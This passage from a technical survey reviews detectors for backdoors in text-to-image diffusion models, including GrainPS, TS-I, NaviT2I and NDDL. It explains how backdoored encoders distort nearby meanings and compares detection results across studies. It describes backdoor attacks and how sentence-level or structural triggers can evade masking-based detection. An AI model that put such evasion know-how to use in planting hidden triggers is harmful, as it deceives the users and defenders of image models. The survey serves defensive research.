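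GrainPS did much worse when Liu and Zhang tested it on the same fifteen attack settings as SET. They set its threshold separately for each model, which gave a false positive rate of about 10% on the four attacks from the original test. It detected 58.2% of the backdoored prompts for Rickrolling with a preset picture, 37.8% for Personalization and 20.2% for EvilEdit. On VillanDiffusion it detected 94.0% in one setting and 17.2% in another. Over all fifteen settings, its recall averaged 36.9% and its false positive rate averaged 11.1%.

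Stricter thresholds cannot explain the whole difference, because on EvilEdit the original test had a recall of 90.6% with a false positive rate of only about 17%. The two teams used different backdoored models and prompts, and Liu and Zhang do not say which of these mattered. In Liu and Zhang's separate test on LoRA files, GrainPS caught 59.9% of the backdoored prompts and wrongly flagged 18.5% of the benign ones. Its recall ranged from 94.2% for one version of MasqLoRA to 3.3% for a version of PoisonLoRA that uses common keywords as triggers.

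GrainPS examines two words at a time, so it can miss triggers made of a longer phrase or a sentence structure, which no single pair contains in full. It can miss triggers defined by meaning for the same reason. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), Liu and Zhang measured a recall of 2.4% on such triggers.

### How a backdoor distorts nearby meanings

A backdoor in the text encoder can change the meaning of harmless phrases, although GrainPS depends on those phrases keeping their normal meaning. Chen and Zhu (2026) found this in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, using a Rickrolling backdoor that made pictures black-and-white whenever the prompt contained the trigger "6". The backdoored model drew a colour picture for "a black and white photo of a cat", although the prompt contained no trigger.

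They define the drift of a prompt x as the difference between its embeddings in the two encoders:

Δf(x) = f_backdoored(x) − f_clean(x)

To explain why prompts near the target drift most, they approximate the drift around the target x₀. For a prompt whose meaning differs from the target's by a small amount δ,

Δf(x₀ + δ) ≈ Δf(x₀) + J · δ

J is the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which the drift changes as the meaning moves in each direction. Training pulls backdoored prompts towards the target and penalises changes to benign embeddings. The target therefore hardly moves, but Chen and Zhu argue that the embedding space around it has to distort to accommodate the prompts pulled towards it. If the target drifts by 0.01 and J is 0.3 in the direction of "grayscale", a grayscale prompt one unit away drifts by about 0.31.

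The formula alone does not prove that J is large near the target, so they measured it by taking groups of similar prompts and dividing the change in drift between neighbours by the distance between them in the clean encoder. This ratio was higher for prompts related to the target style than for unrelated ones. The changes near the target were also concentrated in a few directions, so related prompts tended to shift together.

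Liu and Zhang found that words close to the trigger in meaning or spelling often activated the backdoor too. For example, when "fashion" is the trigger, "fashionable" may also activate it.

Chen and Zhu's Semantic Alignment and Drift (SEMAD) framework measures the damage in two ways. The semantic drift score is one minus the cosine similarity between a prompt's embeddings in the clean and backdoored encoders, so it is zero if nothing has changed. The second part generates an image with each model from the same random noise and uses an untampered CLIP model to compare how well the images match the prompt. A negative difference means the backdoored model followed the prompt less closely.

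The tests for each style used 120 trigger-free prompts related to the target and 120 neutral ones. The related prompts combined 20 subjects with six descriptions, such as "monochrome photo". For an object backdoor with "dog" as its target, the related words included "puppy" and "husky".

| Target of the backdoor | Average drift of related prompts, relative to neutral prompts |
|---|---|
| Black-and-white style | 9.43 times |
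| Blurry style | 3.17 times |
| Dog | 1.50 times |

The images showed the same difference between styles and objects. With the black-and-white backdoor, related prompts lost significantly more CLIP similarity than neutral ones (p < 0.001), and the loss reached 0.10, or about a third of the original score. With the dog backdoor, the difference was not significant (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu still see damage among the worst-affected dog prompts, but the evidence is weak. At the lowest 5%, related prompts had lost 0.026 and unrelated ones 0.023, and at the lowest 1%, unrelated prompts had lost more.

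Struppek and colleagues missed this drift because they averaged similarity over general captions, few of which mention black-and-white photography. The average can be 0.98 even when a small group of prompts is severely damaged.

The effect also depends on how the attacker plants the backdoor. Chen and Zhu found drift with Nightshade, which poisons a model through mislabelled training images, but hardly any with the form of Personalization that learns only a new token's embedding. Because the rest of the model stays frozen, a prompt without that token should produce the same image as before, so the few differences they saw probably came from the generation process. They did not study backdoors planted directly in the U-Net.

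The drift matters for a detector whose baseline for normal prompts comes from the damaged encoder. SET, for example, learns its boundary from benign prompts run through the suspicious model. If few of those prompts are near the attacker's target, later harmless requests in that area may look abnormal. If many are, the boundary may widen to include their distorted values, which would make triggered prompts more likely to pass. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

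GrainPS is partly protected because it uses BERT, which is separate from the suspect model. If the encoder has distorted "monochrome photo", the phrase may differ from "photo" much more in the image model than in BERT. GrainPS would then flag a harmless prompt, although the false alarm would point to a real fault in the encoder. The low false positive rate for Rickrolling suggests that this seldom happens with ordinary captions, but users who often ask for the affected style could see far more false alarms.

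Removing the trigger may not repair the drift. Chen and Zhu argue that concept editing, as used in T2IShield, changes how the encoder represents the trigger, so the distorted prompts, which don't contain the trigger, keep their wrong embeddings. They suggest aligning the whole encoder with a clean one on a wide range of prompts.

### Detectors that use only the text encoder

The clearest example of a detector that relies on text embeddings alone is one form of TS-I, the prompt-level version of TokenScanner. When only the text encoder has changed, TS-I runs the prompt through both the suspicious encoder and a clean copy and takes the largest distance between matching tokens:

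q(x) = maxᵢ ‖h_suspect(x, i) − h_clean(x, i)‖

Here h(x, i) is the vector for token i. Taking the maximum lets a trigger of one or two tokens stand out in a long prompt. TS-I flags the prompt if its score exceeds that of 95% of the benign reference prompts. This directly tests for a relative outlier, because the clean encoder provides the expected positions of the same words.

In Liu and Zhang's tests, TS-I reached an AUROC of 100% on both versions of Rickrolling. It caught every backdoored prompt and wrongly flagged 5.2% of benign prompts for the version that produces a preset picture and 4.4% for the version that adds an attribute. The benign prompts were MS-COCO captions, so the tests give little evidence about benign requests near the attacker's target, where drift would raise the distance even without a trigger.

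The distance is always zero if the encoder is unchanged, so for backdoors in the U-Net, TS-I instead calculates how strongly the changes to the key and value matrices affect each token. This calculation requires the clean model's weights. TS-I took less than a thousandth of a second per prompt on average across all the attacks.

A defender who has the clean encoder could also restore it, which would remove a Rickrolling backdoor completely because the attack changes nothing else. Comparing the two encoders is more useful when the downloaded one includes legitimate changes that the defender wants to keep, but those changes would also increase the distance for benign prompts.

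None of the main detectors for text-to-image backdoors applies a distance, density or clustering test to the suspicious encoder's output without a clean copy of the encoder. Such tests exist for harmful prompts in untampered models. *SafeGuider* (2025) found that benign prompts and prompts designed to evade safety filters form separate clusters in the embedding of the EOS token. HyPE, from *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (2026), draws a boundary around benign prompts in a hyperbolic embedding space and flags prompts outside it. Its objective extends the one-class method used in SET.

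These methods look for harmful content, which a backdoored prompt may or may not produce. If a Rickrolling trigger leads to pornography, a filter that uses the tampered encoder's output could catch it, because the embedding would resemble an explicit request's. A filter with its own clean encoder would embed the prompt's harmless words normally and probably let it through. If the target is harmless, such as a white teapot, neither filter is likely to flag the prompt.

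Clustering can also reveal a backdoor from a single input if the defender varies that input. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) does this for image encoders by gradually masking a picture and clustering the resulting embeddings. A backdoored image's embeddings stay close together while the trigger is visible, then jump elsewhere once the mask covers it. A clean image's embeddings form a single cluster. Removing words from a prompt one at a time should cause a similar jump with Rickrolling, because the embedding stays near the target until the trigger is removed.

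## Masking words and tracking the model's internal state

NaviT2I removes the words of a prompt one at a time and measures how much each removal changes the activity inside the U-Net. A trigger should stand out because removing it switches the backdoor off. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *NaviDet* and renamed it NaviT2I in the version for that October's International Conference on Computer Vision, *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*. Zhai had earlier led the work on the BadT2I attack.

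The researchers began with a crude measure, neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a set level. Using 500 prompts, they masked one token at a time and recorded how much the coverage changed at each denoising step. In Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion prompts, masking the trigger changed the coverage greatly, while masking any other word hardly changed it, because the trigger controlled the whole picture. In BadT2I and EvilEdit prompts, the other words still had influence, but the trigger had more. The gap was already visible in the first steps, so they named it "Early-step Activation Variation".

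A detector built on this gap can work when one word matters much more than the others, even if the trigger doesn't suppress the rest of the prompt.

### From activations to a score

Neuron coverage is too coarse to classify single prompts, so NaviT2I compares the layers' outputs directly. It skips stopwords, which are very common words such as "a" and "on", on the grounds that they appear too often in ordinary text to serve as triggers. It replaces each remaining token of the prompt c in turn with a padding token, producing a masked prompt cₖ each time. The model then runs one denoising step on c and one on each cₖ, always from the same starting noise, so any difference comes from the missing token.

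For a linear layer, a group that includes the attention layers, the change is the average absolute difference between the two outputs:

δₗ(c, cₖ) = 1/(Nₗdₗ) · ‖Aₗ(c) − Aₗ(cₖ)‖₁

Aₗ is the output of layer l, a table of Nₗ rows and dₗ columns, and the double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute values. A convolutional layer produces Dₗ channels, each of which is a grid covering the picture. NaviT2I first averages each channel over its grid, which gives a vector Āₗ, and then compares the averages:

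δₗ(c, cₖ) = 1/Dₗ · ‖Āₗ(c) − Āₗ(cₖ)‖₁

The convolutional formula averages over positions, so it gives zero when a channel's activity moves from the left half of the picture to the right without changing in strength. The linear layers keep positions separate, so their values can still reflect the move.

The sum over all layers, δ(c, cₖ), measures the total effect of token k. This sum is not yet a good sign of a trigger, because removing "cat" from a prompt changes the picture more than removing "red" does, even in a clean model. NaviT2I therefore divides by the distance that the masking moves the text embedding T:

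Vₖ = δ(c, cₖ) / ‖T(c) − T(cₖ)‖₂

The ratio is high when a small change in the text causes a large change in the U-Net. GrainPS corrects for ordinary changes of meaning with a separate language model, whereas NaviT2I uses the suspected model's own text encoder.

Dividing by the change in the embedding could have made Rickrolling triggers harder to detect. Masking the trigger moves the embedding from the attacker's target back to the user's request, so the divisor is large when the detector needs a high ratio. Detection still works in the tests, so the U-Net's activations evidently change by even more than the embedding does.

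The prompt's score compares the highest ratio with the typical one:

S(c) = max(V) / mean(V′)

V′ contains only the ratios below the 75th percentile, so that the trigger's own ratio does not inflate the average. To set the threshold, the defender scores a set of clean prompts, fits a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and flags any new prompt with

S(c) > μ + 1.2σ

This requires no examples of attacks, but it allows a fair number of false alarms, since about 11.5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.2 standard deviations above the mean.

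### A five-word example

In this example, the prompt is "beautiful cat chasing red ball", and an EvilEdit backdoor makes the model generate a zebra for "beautiful cat". EvilEdit does not change the text encoder, so the embedding shifts are the same in the clean and backdoored models. All the numbers are invented.

| Masked word | Embedding shift | Activation change, clean model | Ratio, clean model | Activation change, backdoored model | Ratio, backdoored model |
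|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| beautiful | 10 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 9.0 | 0.90 |
| cat | 15 | 6.0 | 0.40 | 12.0 | 0.80 |
| chasing | 12 | 2.4 | 0.20 | 2.4 | 0.20 |
| red | 8 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| ball | 15 | 4.5 | 0.30 | 4.5 | 0.30 |

In the backdoored model, masking either "beautiful" or "cat" switches the backdoor off, so both words have high ratios. The ratios below the 75th percentile of 0.80 are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, which average 0.25. The score is 0.90 / 0.25, or 3.6. In the clean model, the remaining ratios average 0.22, and the score is 0.40 / 0.22, or about 1.8. If clean prompts had a mean score of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold would be 2.4, and NaviT2I would flag only the backdoored prompt.

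Without the correction for meaning, the backdoored prompt would score 4.0 and the other prompt 2.8. The gap would be narrower because "cat" and "ball" have large effects in any model.

### Why the first step might be enough

NaviT2I runs only the first denoising step, which keeps it cheap. Its developers support this choice with a theorem about how much the network's noise prediction can differ between two prompts, c and c′:

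‖ε(xₜ, t, c) − ε(xₜ, t, c′)‖₂ ≤ O( (1/α) · exp(−1/(2σₜ²)) )

Here σₜ is the noise level, which is high at the start of generation and falls towards zero. The exponential factor is 0.61 when σₜ is 1, 0.14 when it is 0.5, and about 0.000004 when it is 0.2. The prompt can therefore make almost no difference late in generation. Intuitively, a nearly finished image already shows what it depicts, so the network can separate the noise from the picture without using the text.

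The proof assumes a perfectly trained model, a discrete set of possible images, and a probability of the prompt given an image that always lies between α and 1 − α. The last assumption is hard to satisfy with a useful α, because a picture of a teapot practically rules out the caption "boats on a lake". If α is one in a million, the factor 1/α makes the bound a million times larger, and at a noise level of 0.2 it no longer restricts anything. At 0.1 the exponential is so small that the bound is tight again. With a realistic α, the prompt therefore still stops mattering, but at a lower noise level.

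The theorem also gives only an upper limit. It rules out a large effect late in generation but doesn't prove that the effect is large at the first step, and it doesn't distinguish triggers from other differences between prompts.

The researchers tested this more directly by giving backdoored models two prompts during one 50-step generation, one with the trigger and one without, and switching between them partway through. In the published examples, a dog next to a couch for BadT2I and a pizza on a wooden board for Rickrolling, the earlier prompt determined whether the backdoor took effect, even when the later prompt controlled more of the steps. These examples show that the early steps determine the outcome, but they don't isolate the first step. The best evidence for relying on the first step alone is how well the detector works.

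### Results and cost

The main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1,000 MS-COCO captions per attack, half of them with a trigger. For EvilEdit and Personalization, every caption mentioned a cat or a car, and the researchers kept triggered prompts only if the attack worked on them. The last column shows CDA from T2IShield, the best of the older detectors in this comparison.

| Attack | NaviT2I AUROC | NaviT2I accuracy | CDA AUROC |
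|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, preset picture | 99.9% | 91.2% | 94.1% |
| Rickrolling, added attribute | 99.8% | 91.8% | 80.2% |
| VillanDiffusion, "kitty" | 98.9% | 94.5% | 92.6% |
| VillanDiffusion, "mignneko" | 99.9% | 98.9% | 98.0% |
| BadT2I, zero-width space | 97.0% | 91.4% | 62.1% |
| BadT2I, sentence as trigger | 89.7% | 79.2% | 70.7% |
| Personalization, "* car" | 99.8% | 95.6% | 68.5% |
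| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 85.5% | 71.7% | 57.8% |
| Average | 96.3% | 89.3% | 78.0% |

The largest gains over CDA came on attacks that leave most of the image unchanged. The 97.0% here and the 61% for DAA come from different tasks, because both BadT2I backdoors in this test add a patch to the image, while the DAA tests included BadT2I backdoors that replace a motorbike with a bicycle.

EvilEdit remained the hardest to detect. If NaviT2I wrongly flagged 11.5% of the benign prompts there, its 71.7% accuracy means it caught only about 55% of the backdoored ones. On Rickrolling, NaviT2I ranked the prompts almost perfectly, so some threshold would have classified nearly all of them correctly, but the fitted one gave an accuracy of 91.2%. If all those errors were false positives, NaviT2I rejected about 18% of the benign prompts. For "mignneko", the false positive rate cannot have exceeded 2.2%.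 The false positive rate of the μ + 1.2σ rule evidently varies considerably between models. The developers report that their threshold also works on captions from other datasets.

NaviT2I can also run on models without a U-Net. Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses a diffusion transformer, a network that processes the picture as a sequence of patches, and the formula for linear layers applies to it. The developers planted both forms of Rickrolling in that model. NaviT2I reached an AUROC of 99.9% and an accuracy of 88.7% when the target was a preset picture, but only 82.8% and 74.3% when the trigger added an attribute. They could not run T2IShield on this model because it needs the U-Net's attention maps.

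MS-COCO captions contain about six non-stopword tokens, so a typical caption requires seven denoising steps, one for the original prompt and six for the masked versions. That is 7% of a 100-step generation or 14% of a 50-step one. On an RTX 3090, NaviT2I took 1.24 seconds per prompt and FTT took 7.45. Longer prompts require more steps. Many users write long lists of details, and a prompt with thirty non-stopword tokens would need 31 steps, more than half of a 50-step generation.

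### Attackers who know about the masking

The NaviT2I paper tests two ways to evade its detection method, both with BadT2I: spreading the trigger over several tokens, and using a trigger that is not a particular word. The false triggering rate is the share of benign prompts that activate the backdoor.

| Trigger | Attack success rate | False triggering rate | NaviT2I AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 97.8% | 0% | 97.0% |
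| Fixed sentence | 100% | 7.0% | 89.7% |
| Biblical writing style | 28.5% | 16.3% | Not measured |

The sentence trigger made detection harder, but it also activated on 7% of ordinary prompts, so users might notice it. The style trigger barely worked. The developers suspect that the U-Net, which receives text only through cross-attention, is poorly suited to learning such a pattern. They also tested an attack aimed directly at their measure of activation change and report that NaviT2I remained effective.

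The failure of the style trigger is weak evidence about attacks on the text encoder, because the encoder's purpose is to interpret language. IBA successfully backdoors the text encoder with a sentence-structure trigger.

### Learning how generation normally proceeds

NaviT2I assumes that a trigger makes one word unusually influential. Li and colleagues wanted to avoid any such assumption. Their September 2026 detector, Normal Diffusion Dynamics Learning (NDDL), learns from benign prompts how the model's internal state changes from one denoising step to the next, and flags a prompt when the state changes in a way it did not predict.

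The state consists of the cross-attention weights, the latent representation and the predicted noise. NDDL condenses these into a vector rₜ at each step t. For attention, it records how concentrated the weights are, how complex the maps are, how much attention each token receives, and how much the layer's heads (its parallel attention calculations) differ. For the latent representation and the noise, it records the size of the values in each channel, the balance of coarse and fine detail, and several measures of variation. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the vector has roughly 140 numbers per step, compared with 16,384 in the latent representation alone.

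A small neural network G receives rₜ and the step number and predicts the change to the next step, so the predicted state is r̂ₜ₊₁ = rₜ + G(rₜ, t). The error is the mean squared difference between the predicted and the actual state:

Eₜ = (1/d) · ‖rₜ₊₁ − r̂ₜ₊₁‖²

where d is the length of the vector. NDDL then divides part of the generation into short windows Wᵢ, averages the errors in each, and takes the worst window as the score:

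Sᵢ = (1/|Wᵢ|) · Σₜ Eₜ and S = maxᵢ Sᵢ

Suppose the error is 0.8 in steps 21 to 25 and 0.2 in the five steps on either side. With five-step windows, the score is 0.8. Averaging over all fifteen steps gives only 0.4, so a threshold of 0.5 would miss the disturbance. In Li and colleagues' tests, short windows worked better than either single steps or the whole generation. The threshold is μ + mσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve fitted to benign prompts, as in NaviT2I.

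If the prediction error on normal transitions never exceeds ηₜ, and a backdoor shifts the next state by δₜ, then the error on a backdoored prompt is at least ‖δₜ‖ − ηₜ. The backdoored error is therefore certain to be larger than the normal error only if ‖δₜ‖ is more than twice ηₜ. Whether real backdoors cause shifts that large has to be tested experimentally.

There is reason to doubt that a Rickrolling backdoor makes the model's internal state move abnormally. The attack leaves the U-Net unchanged and gives it nearly the same embedding as an ordinary request for a teapot, so the U-Net should draw the teapot in the usual way. To show abnormal movement, Li and colleagues compare each triggered prompt with its trigger-free version. They find clear differences at every step, but any two prompts for different pictures would also differ. The detector nevertheless scored well on Rickrolling, perhaps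 because the copied embedding is imperfect. As with DAA, only a test on a clean model could separate the backdoor's effect from that of the odd character used as the trigger.

### Results on four image models

For each attack, Li and colleagues used 1,000 benign and 1,000 backdoored prompts drawn from DiffusionDB. They tested more familiar attacks as well as STEBA, a 2026 method by Pan and colleagues that speeds up planting a backdoor.

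| Attack | Accuracy, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | AUROC, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Accuracy, Stable Diffusion XL | AUROC, Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 99.0% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| EvilEdit | 98.5% | 98.6% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| MasqLoRA | 98.2% | 98.3% | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| Rickrolling | 98.2% | 98.1% | 97.3% | 97.1% |
| STEBA | 96.8% | 97.0% | 97.2% | 97.0% |

The researchers tested fewer attacks on models with a diffusion transformer and got lower scores. NDDL had an accuracy of 91.2% and an AUROC of 92.7% against Rickrolling on Stable Diffusion 3.5, and an accuracy of 92.3% and an AUROC of 91.7% on PixArt-α.

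NDDL's scores on EvilEdit are high for an attack that T2IShield, DAA and SET had trouble detecting in other teams' tests. STEDF, a detector by Pan and colleagues, also scored high on EvilEdit, with an AUROC of 98.1% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.1% on Stable Diffusion XL. But accuracy and AUROC are almost equal throughout Li and colleagues' tests, which is unusual. If benign and backdoored scores followed bell curves of equal width, an accuracy of 91.2% would correspond to an AUROC of at least 97%. The two figures would match if the AUROC had been calculated from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores. Li and colleagues' AUROC values may therefore not be comparable with those of other detectors.

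A further test on BadT2I shows where NDDL's accuracy comes from, or at least where it does not.

| Parts of the state used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 62.3% |
| Latent representation only | 59.5% |
| Predicted noise only | 62.9% |
| Latent representation and noise | 70.9% |
| Attention and noise | 86.9% |
| Attention and latent representation | 88.8% |
| All three | 99.2% |

None of the three parts does much better than chance by itself. If they were independent signals with normally distributed scores, combining them would give an AUROC of about 70%. The rest of the gain must come from how the parts relate to each other. For example, the network may learn which changes in the picture normally accompany a given pattern of attention, and a trigger could disrupt that relationship even if each part still looks normal. Li and colleagues ran this comparison on only one attack, so it's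 unclear whether other backdoors disrupt the same relationships.

The predictor also affects the results. Using the raw differences between steps worked worst, and a predictor that was not given the step number did better, but not as well as one that was. The sampling procedure made little difference, with AUROC ranging from 97.0% to 99.2% across four common procedures.

### Finding the trigger by substitution

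Once NDDL has flagged a prompt, it looks for the trigger by replacing each token with words that carry little meaning, such as "the", "some" and "with". It first discards any substitute that noticeably changes the scores of benign prompts. For the token at position i, it then calculates

Cᵢ = S(p) − medianᵥ S(p with token i replaced by v)

A large positive value means the prompt looks much more normal without that token. Using the median prevents one unsuitable substitute from skewing the result. Li and colleagues counted a search as successful only if it identified every token of the trigger.

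| Type of trigger | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| Several tokens | 98.5% | 97.2% |
| Special character | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Sentence | 89.2% | 84.3% |

The success rate was 87.5% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 87.1% on PixArt-α. The search takes a lot of computation. With nine substitutes for each token, a prompt of 15 tokens needs 135 further runs, each of which has to reach the steps that NDDL examines. NaviT2I identifies a suspect word with almost no extra computation, because it has already calculated a ratio for every content word.

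### What the two detectors require

Both detectors need white-box access and a set of benign prompts, but they use these differently.

| | NaviT2I | NDDL |
|---|---|---|
| Use of benign prompts | To set the threshold | To train the predictor and set the threshold |
| Work per prompt | One step for the prompt and one for each content token | About 30 steps of normal generation, if it examines steps 16 to 30 |
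| Parts read | Text embedding and layer outputs throughout the denoising network | First cross-attention layer, latent representation and predicted noise |

NDDL's steps are part of generating the image, so they add no computation when the prompt is benign. When the prompt is backdoored, more than half the computation is done before NDDL gives a warning. NaviT2I can warn after the first step, but nearly all of its masked runs are extra computation, and it does them for every user.

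The two methods are also suited to different stages of generation. NaviT2I compares two prompts that start from identical noise, so even a small early difference must come from the masked word. NDDL follows a single run, so it can detect a trigger only once the effect on the picture exceeds the normal uncertainty of its predictions. This may be why its results were weakest in the early steps.

### Triggers spread over a sentence

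Masking one token at a time works when the trigger's influence is concentrated. The NaviT2I paper argues that this holds even for triggers of several tokens, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden makes the backdoor depend on all of them together, so removing any one switches it off, as with "beautiful" and "cat" in the example. The sentence trigger in the paper's tests, "I like this photo.", probably has only two words that aren't stopwords, so its influence is also fairly concentrated.

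A trigger that depends equally on every word would leave no outlier. If all five ratios in the example were close to 0.80, the score would be only slightly above 1, lower than for the clean model. A backdoor that still works after any single word is removed is just as hard to detect, because masking a word changes no more than it would in a benign prompt.

IBA's sentence structure probably belongs to the second case. Replacing "table" with padding in "The child at table drew on big paper" leaves most of the pattern in place. The words "at" and "on" help mark the structure, but NaviT2I never masks them because they are stopwords. Tests in *Trigger without Trace* (2025) support this expectation. After a defence changed the prompt with look-alike letters, synonyms and random edits, IBA still produced its target in 35% of cases, compared with 28% for VillanDiffusion and none for Rickrolling.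 If the structure can still trigger the backdoor after those edits, it should often do so when only one word is masked.

NDDL detects backdoored prompts without masking anything, so it has no comparable reason to miss IBA, but Li and colleagues did not test it against that attack. Its search for the trigger replaces one word at a time, so the search would have the same difficulty as NaviT2I.

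## Measured accuracy across studies

Most teams that introduce a detector also test older ones on the same prompts, so several teams have measured the same detector against an attack of the same name, often with conflicting results. Wang and colleagues tested CDA, T2IShield's covariance method, alongside DAA and found that CDA had an AUROC of 50.3% on BadT2I, no better than guessing. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured 99.8% for CDA on BadT2I in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, the paper that introduced SET.

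The table shows AUROC values from the papers on DAA, SET, NaviT2I and NDDL. UFID, the only detector here that examines finished images, flags a prompt if altered versions of it produce similar images. Where a cell has two values, they are for two backdoors of the same kind. Li and colleagues, who developed NDDL, do not say which T2IShield detector they ran.

| Detector | Tests | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | BadT2I | EvilEdit | IBA |
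|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTT | DAA | 100.0% | 88.9% | 59.9% | 57.1% | 94.1% |
| FTT | SET | 99.9% | 73.3% | 72.3% | 36.3% | 40.9% |
| CDA | DAA | 99.6% | 95.8% | 50.3% | 64.5% | 81.5% |
| CDA | SET | 99.9% | 96.1% | 99.8% | 45.0% | 5.5% |
| CDA | NaviT2I | 94.1% | 92.6%, 98.0% | 62.1%, 70.7% | 57.8% | – |
| FTT or CDA | NDDL | 86.1% | – | 84.6% | 85.8% | – |
| DAA-I | DAA | 98.1% | 99.2% | 60.4% | 78.1% | 95.1% |
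| DAA-I | SET | 84.0% | 74.8% | 87.6% | 79.1% | 72.1% |
| DAA-S | DAA | 99.8% | 99.5% | 61.3% | 80.2% | 97.5% |
| DAA-S | SET | 96.0% | 82.0% | 97.3% | 76.6% | 78.3% |
| UFID | DAA | 98.3% | 99.4% | 70.1% | 53.1% | 65.6% |
| UFID | SET | 37.4% | 99.9% | 28.7% | 49.0% | 13.7% |
| UFID | NDDL | 61.7% | – | 71.4% | 62.2% | – |
| NaviT2I | NaviT2I | 99.9% | 98.9%, 99.9% | 97.0%, 89.7% | 85.5% | – |
| NaviT2I | SET | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 70.8% | 54.9% |
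| NaviT2I | NDDL | 89.1% | – | 96.9% | 95.5% | – |

Some results were consistent across studies. Outside the NDDL tests, FTT and CDA always reached at least 94% on Rickrolling, and no detector in the table exceeded 86% on EvilEdit. The averages obscure much of the disagreement between studies. DAA-S averaged 87.7% in its developers' tests and 86.0% in SET's, but its score on BadT2I rose by 36 points, while its scores on VillanDiffusion and IBA fell by 17 and 19. These changes are much larger than SET's average lead of 9.1 points over DAA-S.

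### Different tests under the same name

Wang and colleagues used the form of BadT2I that replaces an object. SET's developers inserted the trigger into random MS-COCO captions and describe the attack as not tied to specific text, so they probably used the patch or style form. This difference could explain why DAA-S did so much better in their tests.

It does not fully explain the results for CDA. The NaviT2I tests also used MS-COCO captions with BadT2I triggers, the same version of Stable Diffusion, and backdoors that added a patch. CDA scored 62.1% and 70.7% there, far below the 99.8% in the SET tests. CDA's classifier may be part of the reason. Wang and colleagues used a pretrained one, while the SET paper does not specify which it used.

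The choice of benign prompts can also affect measured accuracy. The test of SET on EvilEdit used 500 captions in which "cat" had been changed to "beautiful cat", and 500 random captions as the benign prompts. The two groups therefore differ in subject as well as in the trigger. A program that flagged every prompt containing "cat" would catch all 500 backdoored prompts and wrongly flag only the few random captions that mention a cat, without using any information about the backdoor.

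The same program would fail in the DAA and NaviT2I tests, where the benign and backdoored prompts for EvilEdit had the same subjects. NaviT2I scored 85.5% in its developers' tests and 70.8% in SET's.

A difference in subject can also lower a detector's score. FTT's score of 36.3% on EvilEdit might be low only because captions about cats have more varied attention maps than the average caption. The subject might also have affected SET's result on this attack. Scoring the 500 cat captions without the word "beautiful" would show how much of each result is due to the subject.

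Teams also treat failed attacks differently, but this cannot account for the difference in scores on BadT2I. Wang and colleagues discarded backdoored prompts whose images did not show the attacker's target, while SET's developers describe no such filter. Keeping the failures can lower a score considerably, yet Wang and colleagues, who removed them, got the lower scores. To illustrate the possible effect, if BadT2I succeeded on 47.5% of prompts, as in the original EvilEdit experiments, and a detector ranked all of those above every benign prompt but did no better than chance on the failures, its AUROC would be 0.475 × 100% + 0.525 × 50%, or about 74%.

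Li and colleagues may have calculated AUROC from yes-or-no decisions for the older detectors too. On Rickrolling, NaviT2I's AUROC was 89.1% in their tests and 99.9% in two other sets of tests, but its accuracy was similar in all three.

*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a fourth set of results for NaviT2I and introduces another detector that examines finished images. The BlackMirror column averages the share of backdoored prompts that NaviT2I caught and the share of benign prompts it let through.

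| Attack | NaviT2I tests | SET tests | BlackMirror tests | NDDL tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 91.2% | 88.2% | 92.0% | 88.0% |
| VillanDiffusion | 94.5% | 93.2% | 87.0% | – |
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 91.4% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 96.3% |
| EvilEdit | 71.7% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 94.8% |

On the first three attacks, the teams' results are within eight points of each other. On EvilEdit, the 94.8% result stands out. All four teams used the trigger phrase "beautiful cat", so it cannot explain the difference. The NDDL tests used real users' prompts from DiffusionDB, while the others used captions or caption-style sentences.

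Li and colleagues also ran the older detectors on newer image models. NaviT2I's AUROC on Rickrolling fell from 89.1% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 84.9% on Stable Diffusion XL and 82.5% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. UFID's AUROC fell from 61.7% to 56.5% and then to 40.1%.

### Scores that rank prompts backwards

In the SET tests, CDA had an AUROC of 5.5% on IBA. It separated backdoored from clean prompts about as well as it did for VillanDiffusion, but it usually ranked the clean prompts as more suspicious.

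Even if IBA's training had removed every difference in covariance, the AUROC would be about 50%, so a score of 5.5% suggests some other consistent difference between the two groups, possibly prompt length. IBA's sentence pattern largely fixes the number of words, which can affect CDA's score on short prompts. Wang and colleagues measured 81.5% when they compared sentences containing the same words in a different order, which ruled out any effect of length. SET's developers do not describe their IBA prompts, but if they compared patterned sentences with random captions, CDA may have partly measured length.

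Flipping the score would give CDA 94.5% on IBA but only 0.1% on Rickrolling. Flagging both unusually high and unusually low scores would cover both cases but cause more false alarms. If the cut-off at each end caught 5% of benign prompts, the detector would wrongly flag 10% of them in total.

UFID scored below 50% on four of the five attacks in the SET tests. Its 37.4% on Rickrolling is particularly hard to explain, because a preset picture should make the images more alike. In BlackMirror's tests, the average similarity was 0.93 for backdoored prompts and 0.80 for benign ones. For the version of Rickrolling that only changes the style, the averages were almost equal, at 0.81 and 0.80. But the SET tests probably used a preset picture, since CDA scored 99.9% in them and only 80.2% on the style version in NaviT2I's tests. UFID also scored 99.9% on VillanDiffusion in the SET tests, so a general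 fault in the copy of UFID used there seems unlikely. The SET paper does not explain the result.

### Thresholds that do not carry over

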